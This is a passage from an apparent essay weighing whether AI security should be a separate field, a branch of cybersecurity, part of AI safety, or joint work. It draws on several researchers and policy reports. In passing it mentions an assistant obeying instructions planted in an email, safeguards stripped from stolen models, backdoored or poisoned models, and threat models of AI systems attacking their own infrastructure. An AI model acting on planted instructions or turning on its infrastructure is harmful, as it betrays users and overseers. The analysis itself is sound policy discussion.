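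Technical research ranks low in the cost-effectiveness ranking. Permission frameworks, formal verification, tamper-proof hardware for model weights and confidential computing have the four lowest scores among the leading projects, all 0.03 or less, because they take a lot of effort or many groups already work on them. The projects that score highest mostly involve coordination. The ranking may be good advice for a young profession, but it adds little to the case for a new research discipline.

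Gekker and colleagues claim that AI security is more than an extension of cybersecurity, but they also advise building on existing practice. These positions are compatible, and together they support a specialism that stays close to cybersecurity over one that starts afresh.

### Farlow's warning

Farlow worries that treating AI security as a national security matter shifts attention from the technology to the companies that build it. A government that fears the theft of a model has good reason to pay for guarded buildings, vetted staff and special hardware, but these measures don't help a hospital whose AI assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

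She compares this to the disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when governments wanted built-in access to encrypted messages so they could keep monitoring suspects. Criminals and foreign spies could have exploited the same access, so a measure meant to protect national security would have made everyone less secure. She fears that governments will now put gaining an advantage over rival states ahead of securing AI systems, and may centralise control of the technology in ways that create new weaknesses.

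The agenda partly supports her. Its top priority is deterring foreign states, and several others, including public-private partnerships and background checks, would mainly protect AI companies. This protection could also be expensive. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale in about a year, but would need at least five years and government help to reach level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

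Farlow and Lahav use nearly the same slogan to make different points. Farlow writes that there can be no safe AI without secure AI, meaning that attackers can manipulate the systems people use. Lahav says "you can't be safe if you're not secure", giving the example of a thief who removes the safeguards from a stolen model. Both are right, and the dangers are connected, since a thief can also use the stolen copy to practise attacks on the original. Farlow too has a commercial interest in where the money goes. She bases her warning on her experience of how people discuss the subject, not on spending figures. It is more convincing as a case for balance than as evidence that protecting the companies has already displaced other work.

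### A field of its own

The best argument for a separate field is that someone would be responsible for the problem. Farlow recalls that when she began in 2020, safety researchers did not consider AI security one of their causes, and most security specialists she knew doubted that AI would change their work much. When she founded her company in 2023, she knew of no grants for the subject. This is one person's account, but it fits the evidence that many AI vendors still give outsiders no way to report a flaw.

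A specialist community could also enforce its standard of evidence. Reviewers who specialised in attacking models might have asked for a stronger test of the image defence that Carlini broke by changing one character.

The main drawback of a separate field is duplicated work. Researchers who cut themselves off from cybersecurity could spend years rediscovering its ideas, such as those behind CaMeL. Companies can already choose among AI security frameworks from Cisco, NVIDIA, OWASP and NIST, and each new one gives their staff more to read.

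Vendors also gain from a new category because they can sell another product to customers who already pay for security. Farlow says security staff are tired of AI after more than a decade of supposedly revolutionary products, so they may dismiss a new label as marketing even when the problem is real.

A new field may also become so broad that its name explains little. Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow* lists a talk in which Farlow argues that cybersecurity is a subset of AI security. If AI security included all of cybersecurity, the special weaknesses of learned models could no longer explain why it was a separate field.

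### A branch of cybersecurity

Making AI security a branch of cybersecurity would let companies act now, without waiting for universities to train a new profession, because cybersecurity has the people and the routines. Farlow puts the number of cybersecurity professionals worldwide at about five million, and many of them already manage the passwords, permissions and logs that limit what an AI agent can do. Qi and colleagues note that NIST's general framework for AI risk recommends the Cybersecurity Framework as its reference for security.

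Under this arrangement, security teams would probably neglect the model itself. Most of them don't train models and can't change the weights. They also work on what their employers pay for, which Farlow describes as ransomware, privacy breaches and compliance. A team would have to weigh a possible backdoor in a purchased model against all of these, and might have no way to look for one.

Many organisations have not extended their security routines to AI, even where they could. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them.

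### A part of AI safety

The case for placing AI security within AI safety is that safety researchers already study how models behave and how to train them. Security teams can restrict an agent's tools, but making the model harder to fool requires changing its training. Safety researchers also need worst-case testing for their own work.

The main drawback of treating AI security as part of AI safety is that safety researchers may neglect attacks on today's products, and some security practitioners complain that they do. Funding can reinforce this neglect, as when an American safety programme excluded research on adversaries. Lin and colleagues would add that a broad definition of safety makes it harder to match technical methods to the risk.

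### Joint work under one aim

Qi and colleagues recommend keeping safety and security expertise distinct but using both to manage AI risk as a single goal. They compare this to aviation, where safety means strict standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, and security means screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. These tasks need different specialists, but both protect passengers' lives.

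The tasks also interact. Reinforced cockpit doors keep hijackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and crashed the plane. AI developers face a similar conflict when adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Somebody has to weigh the two effects together, which is difficult if each belongs to a different field with its own measure of success. Qi and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggested in 2023 that the nuclear safety and nuclear security communities would benefit from closer collaboration after a long history of separate treaties and rules.

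The main risk is that nobody takes responsibility for a shared problem. Safety staff may assume that the security team has checked the training data for poisoning, while the security team thinks that is the developers' job. Qi and colleagues want every risk assessment to state safety and security objectives separately, so that neither is overlooked. A company or regulator can also name a person responsible for each.

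Research has no manager who can assign problems in this way, but funders can require mixed teams. Gekker and colleagues recommend this for threat models of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure. They expect a team that lacks either machine learning or cybersecurity specialists to produce threat models that are too abstract to use or too narrow to anticipate new threats.

Joint work is the best-supported arrangement for AI products, because both the weaknesses and the remedies are spread across the model and the software around it. Researchers can still specialise in attacking and defending the model itself. Their questions and standards of evidence differ enough from those of neighbouring fields that they need expert reviewers and long-term funding. Adversarial machine learning is already such a specialism, and it can get those reviewers and that funding without separating from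 cybersecurity or AI safety.
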